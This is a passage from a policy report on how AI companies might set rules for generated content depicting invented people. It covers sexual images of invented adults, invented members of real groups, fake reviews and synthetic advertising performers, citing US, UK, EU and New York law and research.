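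Some adults look young, so a rule based on appearance will sometimes block a picture of an invented woman whom the user honestly imagined as 25. That mistake does little harm, because she has no real age and the user can ask for someone who is plainly an adult. The company should still judge the whole picture, as British law does with its test of the predominant impression. Being short or flat-chested doesn't make a woman a child, and a model that treats either feature as decisive will refuse pictures of many ordinary adult bodies. But a picture of someone who looks 12 should be refused even if the user says she is 25 or the original photograph showed a real adult. *Generative AI*, from a United Nations research institute, counts adults whose pictures offenders have altered to look like children among the victims of this material.

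## Set the rule for sexual and demeaning images of invented adults

A company can refuse every sexual image of a child because hardly anyone has a good reason to want one. Pornography of adults is legal in most democracies and many people watch it, so a blanket refusal would turn away far more legitimate requests. It is hardest to object to a picture of an invented woman apparently enjoying sex that goes only to adults who asked for an AI-made picture and know they have one.

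### Pornography of an invented adult

The main argument for allowing that picture is that it violates nobody's consent. American courts have largely upheld laws against sharing real people's intimate images because the sharing harms particular people. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that this justification does not apply when a picture shows no real person, since nobody has lost her privacy or control over her body.

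A wholly synthetic picture also needs no performer, so no producer can pressure or underpay one. *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography* (Döring, Le and Miller, 2025) analysed 390 Reddit posts from August 2024 and found that some users hoped synthetic pornography would replace the exploitation of human performers. The paper also cites a survey in which queer respondents were more optimistic than others because they thought AI could show a wider range of bodies. Researchers have hardly studied whether these hopes are coming true. In an earlier review of 36 publications on AI pornography, Döring and her co-authors found that nearly all dealt only with deepfakes of real people.

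Many "invented" women are also partly real. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies* describes account owners who put an AI-made face on a stolen video of a little-known creator, using her body and her work without her consent. Under the decision procedure, someone who uploads her video has brought in a real person, so the ordinary likeness rules apply even if no viewer recognises her.

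A service that allows images of invented adults will also get requests for images of real ones. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 14 months of requests on Civitai, a site where users can pay others to make AI content. Requests for adult content grew to a majority, and some asked for explicit deepfakes, which the site bans.

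The arguments against the picture concern performers, deceived viewers and women in general. Performers object that developers trained generators on images of their bodies. Easterbrook-Smith (2025), in *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity*, argues that celebrity deepfakes violate "the agency of all performers whose images are used for training data sets". This seems just as true of pictures of an invented woman. But the objection is to how the developer got the training images, and a developer could meet it by paying performers who agreed to this use.

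It is less clear whether AI pornography takes performers' income. Easterbrook-Smith expects little disruption because viewers value authenticity, including the sense that a real person is enjoying herself. She cites research by Marini and colleagues (2024) in which people found images less arousing when they believed AI had made them. But in *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, by Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026), 649 Czech participants, all attracted to women, rated AI-made nudes as less realistic than photographs of real women but more attractive. However, the team compared only five pictures of each kind. They kept the best of several AI attempts but chose the photographs for their resemblance to a set of computer models. People who find a still picture attractive also may not pay for a monthly subscription.

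There is little evidence about earnings. In 404 Media's *Inside the Booming AI Pimping Industry*, a creator called St James says her monthly views fell from between one and five million to under a million, and that competition from AI accounts is "probably one of the reasons". A swrdata survey in *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income* found that the share of adult creators earning more than $10,000 a month fell from 19.1 percent in 2022 to 13.9 percent in 2025, but age-verification laws may also have contributed to that fall. A creator who loses customers to an openly synthetic rival, like an actor who loses a part to Tilly Norwood, has suffered a setback but has not been wronged.

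Competition becomes a wrong when the seller passes off an AI-generated rival as human. 404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* describes an account with more than 844,000 followers. Its owner labels the woman as AI-generated on Fanvue, where the pornography is sold, but not in her Instagram profile, where customers find her. Tangermann (2026), in *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments That Make It Clear*, quotes older men offering comfort and compliments to AI-generated gymnasts and mechanics. Some may be playing along, but a man who pays for what he thinks is a real woman's attention has lost money through deception. If Marini's result holds, accurate labels would also help human performers, because some customers would lose interest in AI-generated ones.

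The remaining objection is that such pictures change how viewers see real people. *AI porn isn't regulated*, from Global Voices (2026), raises the worry that AI images of emaciated young men will worsen body image among gay men. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) found that listeners described one sexualised synthetic voice, "the Parisian temptress", as "soooo cringe", and criticises the voices for their dated stereotypes. Neither source shows that such images or voices changed how anyone treats women or thinks about their own body.

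Research on conventional pornography is much larger but does not settle the matter. A 2016 meta-analysis by Wright and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that people who watched more pornography reported more sexual aggression. A later one by Ferguson and Hartley found no reliable link for non-violent pornography and only a weak one for violent pornography. Aggressive men may simply watch more of it. So the drafter who wrote "unknown" for the amount of harm to women still has to write "unknown", and a ban on the labelled picture fails the test. The rule should be:

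> A sexual image of an invented person who is plainly an adult is acceptable if it uses no real person's recording or likeness and nobody presents the invented person as real.

Companies can still choose not to make pornography, and platforms already set different rules. According to Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026), Fansly banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025, while Fanvue welcomes wholly synthetic creators.

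### Violent scenes under British law

The United Kingdom bans some pornography of adults even if no one was hurt in making it. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess "extreme" pornography, which includes explicit and realistic scenes of rape or life-threatening acts. The people shown need not be real, as long as a reasonable person would think they were. The ban can therefore cover staged scenes and photorealistic AI-made images, but not obvious cartoons.

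The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies the same test to pornography showing strangulation or suffocation and to pornography showing sex between close relatives. Actors who pretend to be brother and sister count as relatives unless the pretence is fanciful. Possession carries up to two years in prison and publication up to five.

A label may not help much, because both new offences depend on what a reasonable person would think when "looking at the image". A caption beside the picture therefore seems irrelevant to whether the people look real, though a label inside the picture might count. The Act also gives people who took part in the scene a defence if nobody suffered non-consensual harm. A couple who film themselves can use this defence, but a man who generates the same scene with an invented couple can't, because he wasn't a participant. The law therefore treats him more harshly than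 the couple, although making his version put nobody at physical risk.

That result makes sense only if the aim is to change what viewers see and perhaps copy, or to spare prosecutors from having to prove that a victim was real. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act took effect, but in late August the official text still marked these offences as prospective. A company with British users should check whether the offences are in force, and refuse photorealistic scenes of these kinds once they are.

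### Three invented members of real groups

An invented person can also represent a group. Viewers may then draw conclusions about the group's real members, who never agreed to be represented this way.

**Influencers with Down's syndrome.** CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 accounts on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok that impersonated people with Down's syndrome. Only a few disclosed that they used AI. One account, with more than 130,000 followers, promoted content on an adults-only site, and its owner told CBS, "I make good money from it." Another claimed to be raising money for the National Down Syndrome Society, which had never heard of her. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* described a linked network of accounts that had taken real women's videos and altered the women's faces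 to suggest the condition.

The accounts deceived followers and perhaps donors, took videos from the women who made them, and demeaned people with Down's syndrome. Alex Bolden, who has the condition and spent years building a following of 24,000, told CBS that it was not right "to steal our stories just to get attention online". eNCA's *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women* reports that one such TikTok video had four million views, and that disabled women in Britain are nearly twice as likely as other women to be sexually assaulted. That makes it a serious worry that the videos might raise the risk, but it does not show that they do. Journalists have so far counted accounts, followers and views, but nobody has measured whether the videos change how viewers treat disabled people.

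The deception can do harm even when the picture is flattering. *No son macetas hechas por un joven con síndrome de Down* (Díaz-Merry, 2026) exposed a TikTok profile selling plant pots supposedly handmade by a young man with Down's syndrome, who was AI-generated. The portrayal wasn't degrading, but it misled buyers into thinking they were supporting a real person.

**The food-stamp videos.** During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, when payments under the federal food aid programme SNAP were at risk, AI-made videos showed women, many of them Black, complaining about the cuts or admitting to abusing the programme. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes one in which a woman appears to tell a television reporter about selling food stamps for cash, which is a crime. Hundreds of commenters vilified her, some in openly racist terms, and others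 attacked the programme. Fox News reported one of the videos as real on 31 October, then revised the article and added an editor's note, according to Black Enterprise's *Fake News! Fox News Falls For Racist AI Video Of Black Woman* (2025).

The videos deceived viewers and a national news organisation, and demeaned Black women and people who rely on food aid. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* reports millions of views but says only that the videos were "potentially" contributing to misconceptions. That caution is right because angry commenters may have held the same opinions before they saw the videos. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) mentions a user who knew a clip was fake but still urged others to share it because it supported what they already believed about fraud.

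There is older evidence, however, that such a figure can change opinions. In 1999 the political scientist Franklin Gilliam described an experiment in which people watched a news story about a mother on welfare, whose race he varied. After seeing a Black mother, white viewers supported welfare programmes less and stereotyped Black people more. This was one experiment, long before AI video, and it measured only immediate reactions. But researchers could repeat it with the food-stamp videos and add a group that sees a clear label. A drafter would learn far more from that than from another count of views.

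Charities have begun to use AI-made pictures of suffering people. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "poverty porn 2.0". The Guardian's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* reports that Alenichev collected more than 100 examples from social media campaigns, including children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. He and others think the practice is growing because synthetic pictures are cheap and nobody has to ask a subject for consent. The United Nations also posted a video with AI-made re-enactments of wartime rape, and took it down after The Guardian asked about it.

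If the charities did not label the pictures, they deceived donors, though not in the same way as the plant-pot seller, because the hunger is real even if the child isn't. The pictures demean the people they reduce to tears and mud. Nobody has measured whether they change donations, trust in charities or attitudes to Africans. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* accepts that saving money could justify using AI, but not repeating the old stereotypes. A post on redasadki.me goes further and blames the aid sector's "colonial mindset" rather than AI. Both have a point, since photographers took this kind of picture of real children for decades. Labelling the pictures would end the deception, but they would be just as demeaning.

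### Why not ban group libel?

A legislator might make it illegal to defame a group, as Illinois did in 1917. Its law banned any publication, including a film or play, that portrayed "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in citizens of any race or religion and exposed them to contempt. The law did not require a named victim, so a film about an invented woman could have broken it.

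In 1950 Joseph Beauharnais, who led a white supremacist group in Chicago, distributed leaflets that accused Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes. A court fined him $200. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that if a state can punish a libel against one person, it can punish the same libel against a defined group.

The Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but later cases removed most of its legal basis. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) applied the First Amendment to libel and required proof that a statement concerned the person suing. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protected even advocacy of violence unless it was meant to cause imminent lawless action and likely to do so. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) struck down a ban on certain racist symbols because it singled out disfavoured views. American judges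 now cite *Beauharnais* mostly for the general point that libel can be punished.

*American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985) is the case most relevant to pornography. Indianapolis had allowed women to sue over pornography that showed women as subordinate, a law whose rationale resembled Levy's argument that eroticised inequality harms women as a group. The Seventh Circuit accepted that such depictions tend to keep women subordinate but struck the law down because it preferred one view of women to another, so an American legislature could prove group harm and still lose in court.

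Other democracies give legislators more room to restrict hateful material. Germany punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial or religious groups and attacks on their members' human dignity. Canada punishes the wilful promotion of hatred against an identifiable group, and its Supreme Court narrowly upheld that law in *R v Keegstra* (1990). English law covers threatening, abusive or insulting material that is intended or likely to stir up racial hatred. None of these laws requires an individual victim, and all three could apply to images of invented people.

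But they would do little about the three cases above. The aid pictures are meant to draw sympathy, and the Down's syndrome accounts to draw money and admiration, so neither promotes hatred. Some of the food-stamp videos might, depending on their wording. But a prosecutor would struggle with a calm interview in which an invented woman confesses to fraud, even though it may be more persuasive than a hateful one. In all three cases, viewers took an invented person as proof of something about real people.

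### A rule with two questions

A drafter can use that common feature by asking whether the content offers the invented person as evidence about a real group, and whether it presents the person as real. The rule for an AI company would then be:

> Do not make realistic content that presents an invented person as real and uses their traits, words or actions as evidence about a real group.

An invented person is offered as evidence if the content invites viewers to use that person to draw conclusions about real members of the group. One check is to imagine telling viewers that the person doesn't exist. If the content would no longer support its point, as with the food-stamp interview, the person was offered as evidence. Whether someone is "presented as real" depends on what the likely audience would think, and a news microphone or a claim to be a real advocate is a strong sign that they are.

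The rule applies whether or not the portrayal is insulting. It forbids an invented immigrant who thanks taxpayers for a new life as well as one who boasts about benefit fraud, if the maker passes them off as real, because both give false testimony. Reviewers therefore don't have to decide which stereotypes are acceptable, and it is harder to accuse the company of taking sides.

If only one answer is yes, a lighter response is usually enough. An account that sells subscriptions by presenting an invented woman as real, without claiming that she speaks for any group, needs an honest label. A labelled charity picture of an invented hungry child isn't evidence of anything, and the charity can decide whether it is in good taste. If both answers are no, the content doesn't break this rule, although an openly fictional cartoon that depicts a race as vermin may still break the company's rule against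 hateful content.

The rule forbids the Down's syndrome accounts as they stand, because they present invented people as real and offer their lives as testimony about the condition. An uncomfortable consequence is that it would not forbid labelled pornography of an invented adult with Down's syndrome, made without stolen video. Adults with Down's syndrome have sexual lives, and a rule that treated any sexual picture of them as degrading would insult them too. A company may still refuse to make material that sells a disability as a fetish, but it should admit that it is making a moral judgement.

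The rule allows most satire. Thompson (2025), in *Fake Video Of Trump Supporters Without Their Red MAGA Hats*, checked a TikTok clip of supposed Trump voters queuing at a food bank with their red hats off. The creator had labelled it as AI-generated, it carried the watermark of the video generator Sora, and its caption began "I bet". The joke still works if you know that nobody in the queue exists. A labelled clip mocking people on food aid must get the same treatment, even if a reviewer finds it less funny. But the clip was fact-checked, so somebody evidently wondered whether it was real, and people who repost a video often drop the caption. Realistic satire should therefore carry its label in the picture itself.

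The rule easily allows a novel with an unpleasant character, because readers know that the character is invented. Fiction can still hurt a group. In 1863 Eliza Davis, a Jewish reader, wrote to Charles Dickens that Fagin, the villain of *Oliver Twist*, was a great wrong to her people. Dickens later removed many of the references to Fagin as "the Jew". Her criticism led to the change without anyone forbidding the character. A model that helps a novelist should likewise write the thief or bigot that the story needs and leave readers to criticize the character. It should stop if the user then wants the thief's confession rewritten as a real police interview.

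The charity that wants to protect a real survivor is a harder test. Suppose a woman describes being raped by soldiers, and the charity gives her a synthetic face so that the soldiers can't find her. She seems real, and the film offers her as evidence about a real group, but the evidence is her true testimony and only her face is invented. David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) did something similar for gay people fleeing persecution, using volunteers' faces and telling viewers at the start that it had disguised people for their safety.

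The model should help this charity if the words are the survivor's own, she has agreed to how she will appear, and the film tells viewers that her face is synthetic. The charity should also choose an ordinary face and setting, since adding a tear or a ruined village would change her testimony. A charity can't justify inventing a survivor by saying that it is protecting real ones. Plan International said it used AI pictures in a 2023 campaign against child marriage to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls, but it has since advised its staff against using AI to depict individual children. A charity with no particular survivor to protect can say that its picture is an illustration, or hire a local photographer to photograph someone who gives permission.

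## Set the rule for fake reviewers, endorsers and performers

A charity with no survivor to film can photograph someone who gives permission, and a plumber with no good reviews can ask his customers for some. If he invents customers instead, a householder who hires him may lose money, even though he has copied nobody's face. Consumer law handles this more easily than image laws do, because its test is whether a seller misled buyers, who are real people in this case.

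### Reviewers who do not exist

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began work on a rule about reviews in November 2022. The first problem on its list was reviews or endorsements "by people who do not exist", according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The final rule (16 CFR Part 465) took full effect on 21 October 2024. A business breaks it by writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was.

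A review from an invented customer breaks the rule on every count, because someone who doesn't exist can't have hired a plumber. Mentioning existence therefore adds little to what the rule forbids, though it saves investigators from arguing about an imaginary person's experience. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which has the full rule attached, summarises this ban without mentioning existence.

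The rule distinguishes reviews, which appear on sites that collect them, from testimonials, which are advertising. A message counts as a consumer testimonial if consumers "are likely to believe" that it reflects a real customer's opinions or experience. This test matters for AI-made spokespeople because it depends on what the audience is likely to believe.

The ban on writing, creating or selling false reviews has no knowledge requirement in its text, but a business that buys reviews of itself, or spreads testimonials about itself, breaks the rule only if it "knew or should have known" that they were false. A plumber who pays a stranger for two hundred five-star reviews therefore can't avoid liability by not asking where they came from. To fine any business, the government must also show under the FTC Act that the business knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances made this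 obvious.

Sites that merely host reviews are exempt, and so are businesses that ask all their customers to post reviews. A separate provision bans anyone from buying or selling fake followers, views and likes for commercial use if they knew or should have known they were fake. The ban expressly covers accounts "not associated with a real individual".

The FTC confirms in its published answers to businesses that buyers can't sue under the rule. A rival plumber can sometimes sue for false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act, but enforcing this rule is up to the government, which has started slowly. On 22 December 2025 the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. The letter template's examples of misconduct are paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and getting reviews from people who had never used the product. By then,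 according to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission had alleged a breach of the rule in only one lawsuit, against the company Growth Cave, over testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for it. The reviewers in the letter's examples and in the lawsuit all seem to have been real people.

A May 2026 case is much closer to the invented customer. The FTC announced a complaint against Premium Home Service, an Illinois company that allegedly used made-up five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from actual customers. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the complaint also accuses the company of posing as a local repair business when it employed no technicians and often failed to do the promised work. The Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed the case, partly under the review rule. The company had allegedly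 used fabricated business names since at least 2018, years before chatbots could write its reviews, so sellers don't need AI to invent customers. AI makes it easier to give each invented customer a face and a different story.

### Is the maker of the writing tool liable?

Rytr sold subscriptions to an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, and so would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials, and the FTC approved the ban that December over two dissents.

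The Commission cancelled the ban a year later, on the day it sent the warning letters. The White House's AI Action Plan had directed it to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first FTC action under the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons, which are more useful to a drafter.

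Under American consumer law, a company that gives others the means to deceive can be liable. Under the order, this applies in at least three situations: the company supplies the deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The Commission decided that none of these applied to Rytr. The complaint had not identified any published false review, and by its own account the tool could help an honest customer write a first draft. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew they would deceive anybody. A second charge, that the service was unfair to consumers, failed because the complaint had not shown a likely injury.

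Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024 and chaired the Commission by the time of the reversal, had argued that the case against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils and printers. But if a user types "plumber, five stars" and gets back a story about a leak on a Sunday night, the tool has made up the false experience, which a pencil can't do. Ferguson's objection to the evidence was stronger, because an agency that alleges harm to buyers ought to identify a buyer who could have read one of the reviews.

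The reversal doesn't give toolmakers immunity. It concerned the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and left open whether a company whose tool writes an invented review "creates" it under Part 465. A toolmaker with reason to know what its customer is doing can still be liable. An AI company whose tool is asked for fifty reviews of one business, each written as a different customer, has much better evidence of the user's purpose than a seller of ordinary writing supplies has.

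The United Kingdom's ban is wider. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, defines a fake review as one that purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. That definition covers invented reviewers without having to mention whether the reviewer exists. The Act treats submitting or commissioning a fake review as unfair in all circumstances, so the regulator doesn't have to show that the review changed anyone's purchase. Companies that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out, whereas the American rule exempts them. The Act also forbids offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews. A general writing assistant probably falls outside that ban, but one marketed to traders as a source of invented customers would be hard to defend. The Competition and Markets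 Authority can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

### What invented praise costs a buyer

The earlier phone-cable example assumed that each buyer lost ten cents. Akesson and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023). They asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. One product was better than the rest, one was worse and three were average. Participants who saw fake positive reviews of the worst product were more likely to choose it than those who saw no fake reviews. The researchers estimated the loss at about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

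If the same rate applied to a ten-dollar cable, each buyer would lose

$10 × 0.12 = $1.20,

and two million buyers would lose $2.4 million, twelve times the original guess. The rate may not carry over, though. The experiment put the fake praise on a product that was known to be inferior, and a seller who invents reviewers for a perfectly good cable does less damage. The loss is also of a different kind. Prices were equal in the experiment, so buyers lost by getting a worse product, not by paying more.

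*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) suggests that fake reviews mislead buyers rather than help good new products get noticed. The study followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups, typically by refunding the purchase price after a five-star review. Ratings and sales rose at first. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, especially for new products. Buyers who had trusted the praise were apparently disappointed. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but usually months later, after the seller had made the sales.

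The reviewers in that market were real people who had received the product. Their reviews were false because sellers gave refunds only in return for praise, which Part 465 also forbids. A rule that covered only fabricated people would miss this large trade, which does the same damage, and sellers could avoid the rule by paying real people.

Buyers can't be expected to spot the fakes. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and the language models the team tested did no better. People did worse than in the recent experiments with portraits, perhaps because a short review contains so few clues. Akesson and colleagues had found that teaching shoppers about fake reviews cut the loss by 44 percent, but advice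 about suspicious wording will probably help less now that fake reviews read like real ones.

Meng and colleagues recommend that sites check whether the reviewer bought the product. This would stop fake reviews from people who never bought it, but it wouldn't have stopped the Facebook trade, where the purchases were genuine. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported in 2025 that about 3 percent of the Amazon reviews it examined were AI-written and that most of those carried a verified-purchase badge. Some of these reviews may have come from honest customers who wanted help with their English. Neither a detector nor a badge shows whether a review describes a real experience.

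The sentence that a ban has to complete would here be "Without this ban, people who shop where sellers invent customers would get worse products, because false praise steers them to inferior ones." Akesson and colleagues' experiment suggests that these shoppers would lose perhaps 12 cents per dollar. No other ban on fabricated people considered so far in this report has as good an estimate.

### New York's label for synthetic performers

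The review rule doesn't cover an invented model who wears a coat in an advertisement, because she doesn't claim to have bought it. New York's synthetic performer law, in force since 9 June 2026, does cover her. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), it is the first state law aimed at digitally created human performers in commercial advertising.

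The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset, made or altered with generative AI or other software, that is intended to give the impression of a human performance. The apparent performer must be "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". This is the opposite of most likeness laws, which require an identifiable person. The definition excludes Elena, the recipe-site baker with Emily Blunt's face, if people recognise Blunt, who would then have to rely on her own rights.

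An advertiser with "actual knowledge" that its advertisement contains a fake performer must disclose the performer conspicuously. Unlike the federal review rule, the law doesn't cover an advertiser that merely should have known. Croke Fairchild points out that keeping careful records of how its pictures were made may give a company the knowledge that triggers the duty. The firm still recommends keeping them, because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court.

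The law exempts:

- audio advertisements
- advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech
- newspapers, broadcasters and other media that merely carry somebody else's advertisement
- advertisements for films, games and similar works, if the performer appears in them as she does in the work.

A trailer for Tilly Norwood's film would therefore be exempt, but a perfume advertisement starring her would need a label.

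The label is compulsory even if the rest of the advertisement is accurate. The bill's official justification, which the law firm MSK quotes, is that undisclosed synthetic performers "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction". The same reasoning supports labelling harmless training videos. A shopper may also have a more practical interest in the label, because she looks at the model to judge how a coat hangs, and a synthetic model never wore the coat.

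But the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the law, and a label may also protect human models from cheaper competition. That could matter in court, because in *Zauderer* (1985) the US Supreme Court let states make advertisers disclose plain facts if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception. Croke Fairchild expects that somebody may challenge New York's law as compelled speech, though it knew of no major case by the end of August 2026. The law makes no exception for extras, and the state would find it harder to defend a label on an advertisement where a synthetic figure crosses the street in the background than on the coat advertisement.

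### The European labels

The AI Act divides duties between the company that supplies a generator and the business that uses it. Suppliers must mark synthetic pictures, sound, video and text in a form that software can read. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers those systems too.

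The business's own duty to label deep fakes has also applied since 2 August. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this duty covers realistic people who never existed. An advertiser can't rely on the supplier's hidden mark, because viewers won't notice it. Films and satire may use a less obtrusive label, but a teleshopping video in which simulated consumers demonstrate a product may not, according to an example in the guidelines.

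Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* explains that under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the label must include the letters "AI", and in a video it should appear at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations* notes that businesses don't have to relabel content they generated before 2 August, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

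Europe's test depends on what the likely audience would believe, while New York's depends on what the advertiser knew. Europe's rule also covers radio advertisements. But the deep fake duty doesn't extend to written reviews, and the separate duty to label text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. EU consumer law has banned false consumer reviews directly since 2022. The law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* warns that leaving out an AI label could itself be a misleading omission under consumer and advertising law.

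This table shows how the rules treat some common cases, assuming that a business made the content and knew the person was invented.

| Content | FTC review rule | New York label | EU deep fake label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written review by an invented customer | Banned | Not covered | Not covered, but consumer law bans it |
| Picture of an invented model in a coat | Not covered | Required | Required if viewers would think her real |
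| Video of an invented customer praising the coat | Banned if viewers would believe a real customer's experience lies behind it | Required | Required if viewers would think her real |
| Invented presenter's voice on the radio | Banned only if it passes as a customer's testimonial | Exempt | Required if listeners would think it real |

### Two hundred violations

Suppose the plumber's two hundred invented reviews count as two hundred violations of the federal rule. The FTC's warning letters gave the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation, and KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) was still quoting that figure in August. The most he could owe is

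200 × $53,088 = $10,617,600.

New York charges $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Two hundred violations of its law by a coat seller would cost

$1,000 + 199 × $5,000 = $996,000.

The federal sum is a maximum. Courts must consider how blameworthy the business was and what it can afford, so no court would order a local plumber to pay $10.6 million. New York's amounts are fixed, but its law doesn't define a single violation. If the coat seller shows one picture in two hundred places, that might be one violation or two hundred, so the penalty could be anywhere from $1,000 to $996,000. A drafter who wants predictable penalties should define what counts as one violation.

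### What a label does to trust

Advertisers have a reason to avoid AI labels, because people often trust disclosed AI less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those who said nothing. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use. The experiments covered tasks such as grading and design, so they are only indirect evidence about advertising. If the result carries over, honest advertisers will lose customers to dishonest ones unless labels are compulsory and the rule is enforced.

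A label may not reduce a message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Most participants believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the arguments persuaded them. That may be reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A testimonial is different because its value depends on somebody having used the product. Researchers should repeat the experiment with reviews to see whether labelling the customer as AI-generated makes readers trust the review less, as it should.

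Croke Fairchild says flatly that labelling an AI-made customer as synthetic does not make her endorsement lawful. That is good advice for an advertiser, but the rule's definition allows slightly more. Viewers who see the label "AI-generated performer" learn that the face is artificial, but they may still think she is speaking a real customer's words. If the advertisement makes it unmistakable that nobody had the experience, viewers are no longer likely to believe the message reflects a real customer's experience, so it isn't a testimonial. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2024) treat a scene of two shoppers discussing detergent in a supermarket as "obviously fictional", and so not as an endorsement.

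### The rule

An AI company can combine the ban on false experience with the duty to disclose:

> Do not present an invented person's experience of a product, service or business as a real customer's. Invented models, presenters and influencers may appear in advertising if the audience can easily see that they are not real.

The ban applies to fake one-star reviews of a rival as well as five-star reviews of oneself. It also applies to invented experts, such as a nonexistent "dermatologist" who says she recommends a cream to her patients.

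Disclosed virtual influencers are acceptable under this rule. Lu, the animated presenter of the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, has shown products to millions of followers, who can see that she is a cartoon. Realistic figures need more care. In August 2025 the American edition of *Vogue* carried a Guess advertisement that disclosed its AI-made model in small print. A disclosure that readers have to hunt for is inadequate. An advertisement that labels its model as AI-made should still show the clothes as they are, including how they fit.

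A disclosed AI influencer can say that a lipstick comes in six shades, since that is true whoever says it. She shouldn't say that a cream cleared her acne in a fortnight, because she isn't a real person and has never used it. Followers who know this may still take the claim as information about the cream. If the company has evidence for the claim, she can cite that instead. She can also read out a real customer's review, provided that the customer agreed and the advertisement says that the person on screen isn't the customer.

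For a model that writes text, the difference is mostly where the experience comes from. If a user says that the plumber came late but fixed the leak and charged a fair price, the model should turn that into a readable review without inventing details. If the user supplies only "five stars, plumber", it should ask what happened. If the business owner wants twenty reviews written as if by different customers, the model should decline and offer to draft a message asking real customers for reviews.

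Some requests for invented reviews are harmless. A web designer may need filler text for an unpublished page, a teacher may want examples for a lesson on fraud, and a novelist may need bad reviews of a fictional hotel. The model can help all of them, and can make the designer's filler obviously fake by naming the customer "Sample Reviewer". It will sometimes help write a fraudulent review, because a shop owner can pose as a customer and supply details of an invented visit. The model can't check his story, but the site that publishes the review can at least check whether he bought anything.

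## Set the rule for sockpuppets, false experts and astroturfing

The plumber with two hundred invented customers deceives people in two ways. None of those customers had a pipe repaired, and one man was behind all two hundred. In politics, an operator often needs only one of these deceptions. He can invent an economist so that readers trust a tariff argument they can't check, or invent five hundred residents with no qualifications so that a council thinks the town is angry.

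Each of the five hundred invented people is a sockpuppet, an identity that hides its operator. Using them together is astroturfing, presenting organised activity as the spontaneous opinion of many independent people. Inventing the economist misleads readers about how far to trust one person, whereas inventing the residents misleads the council about how many people hold an opinion, and can do so even if no sentence in their letters is false.

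### How true sentences can mislead

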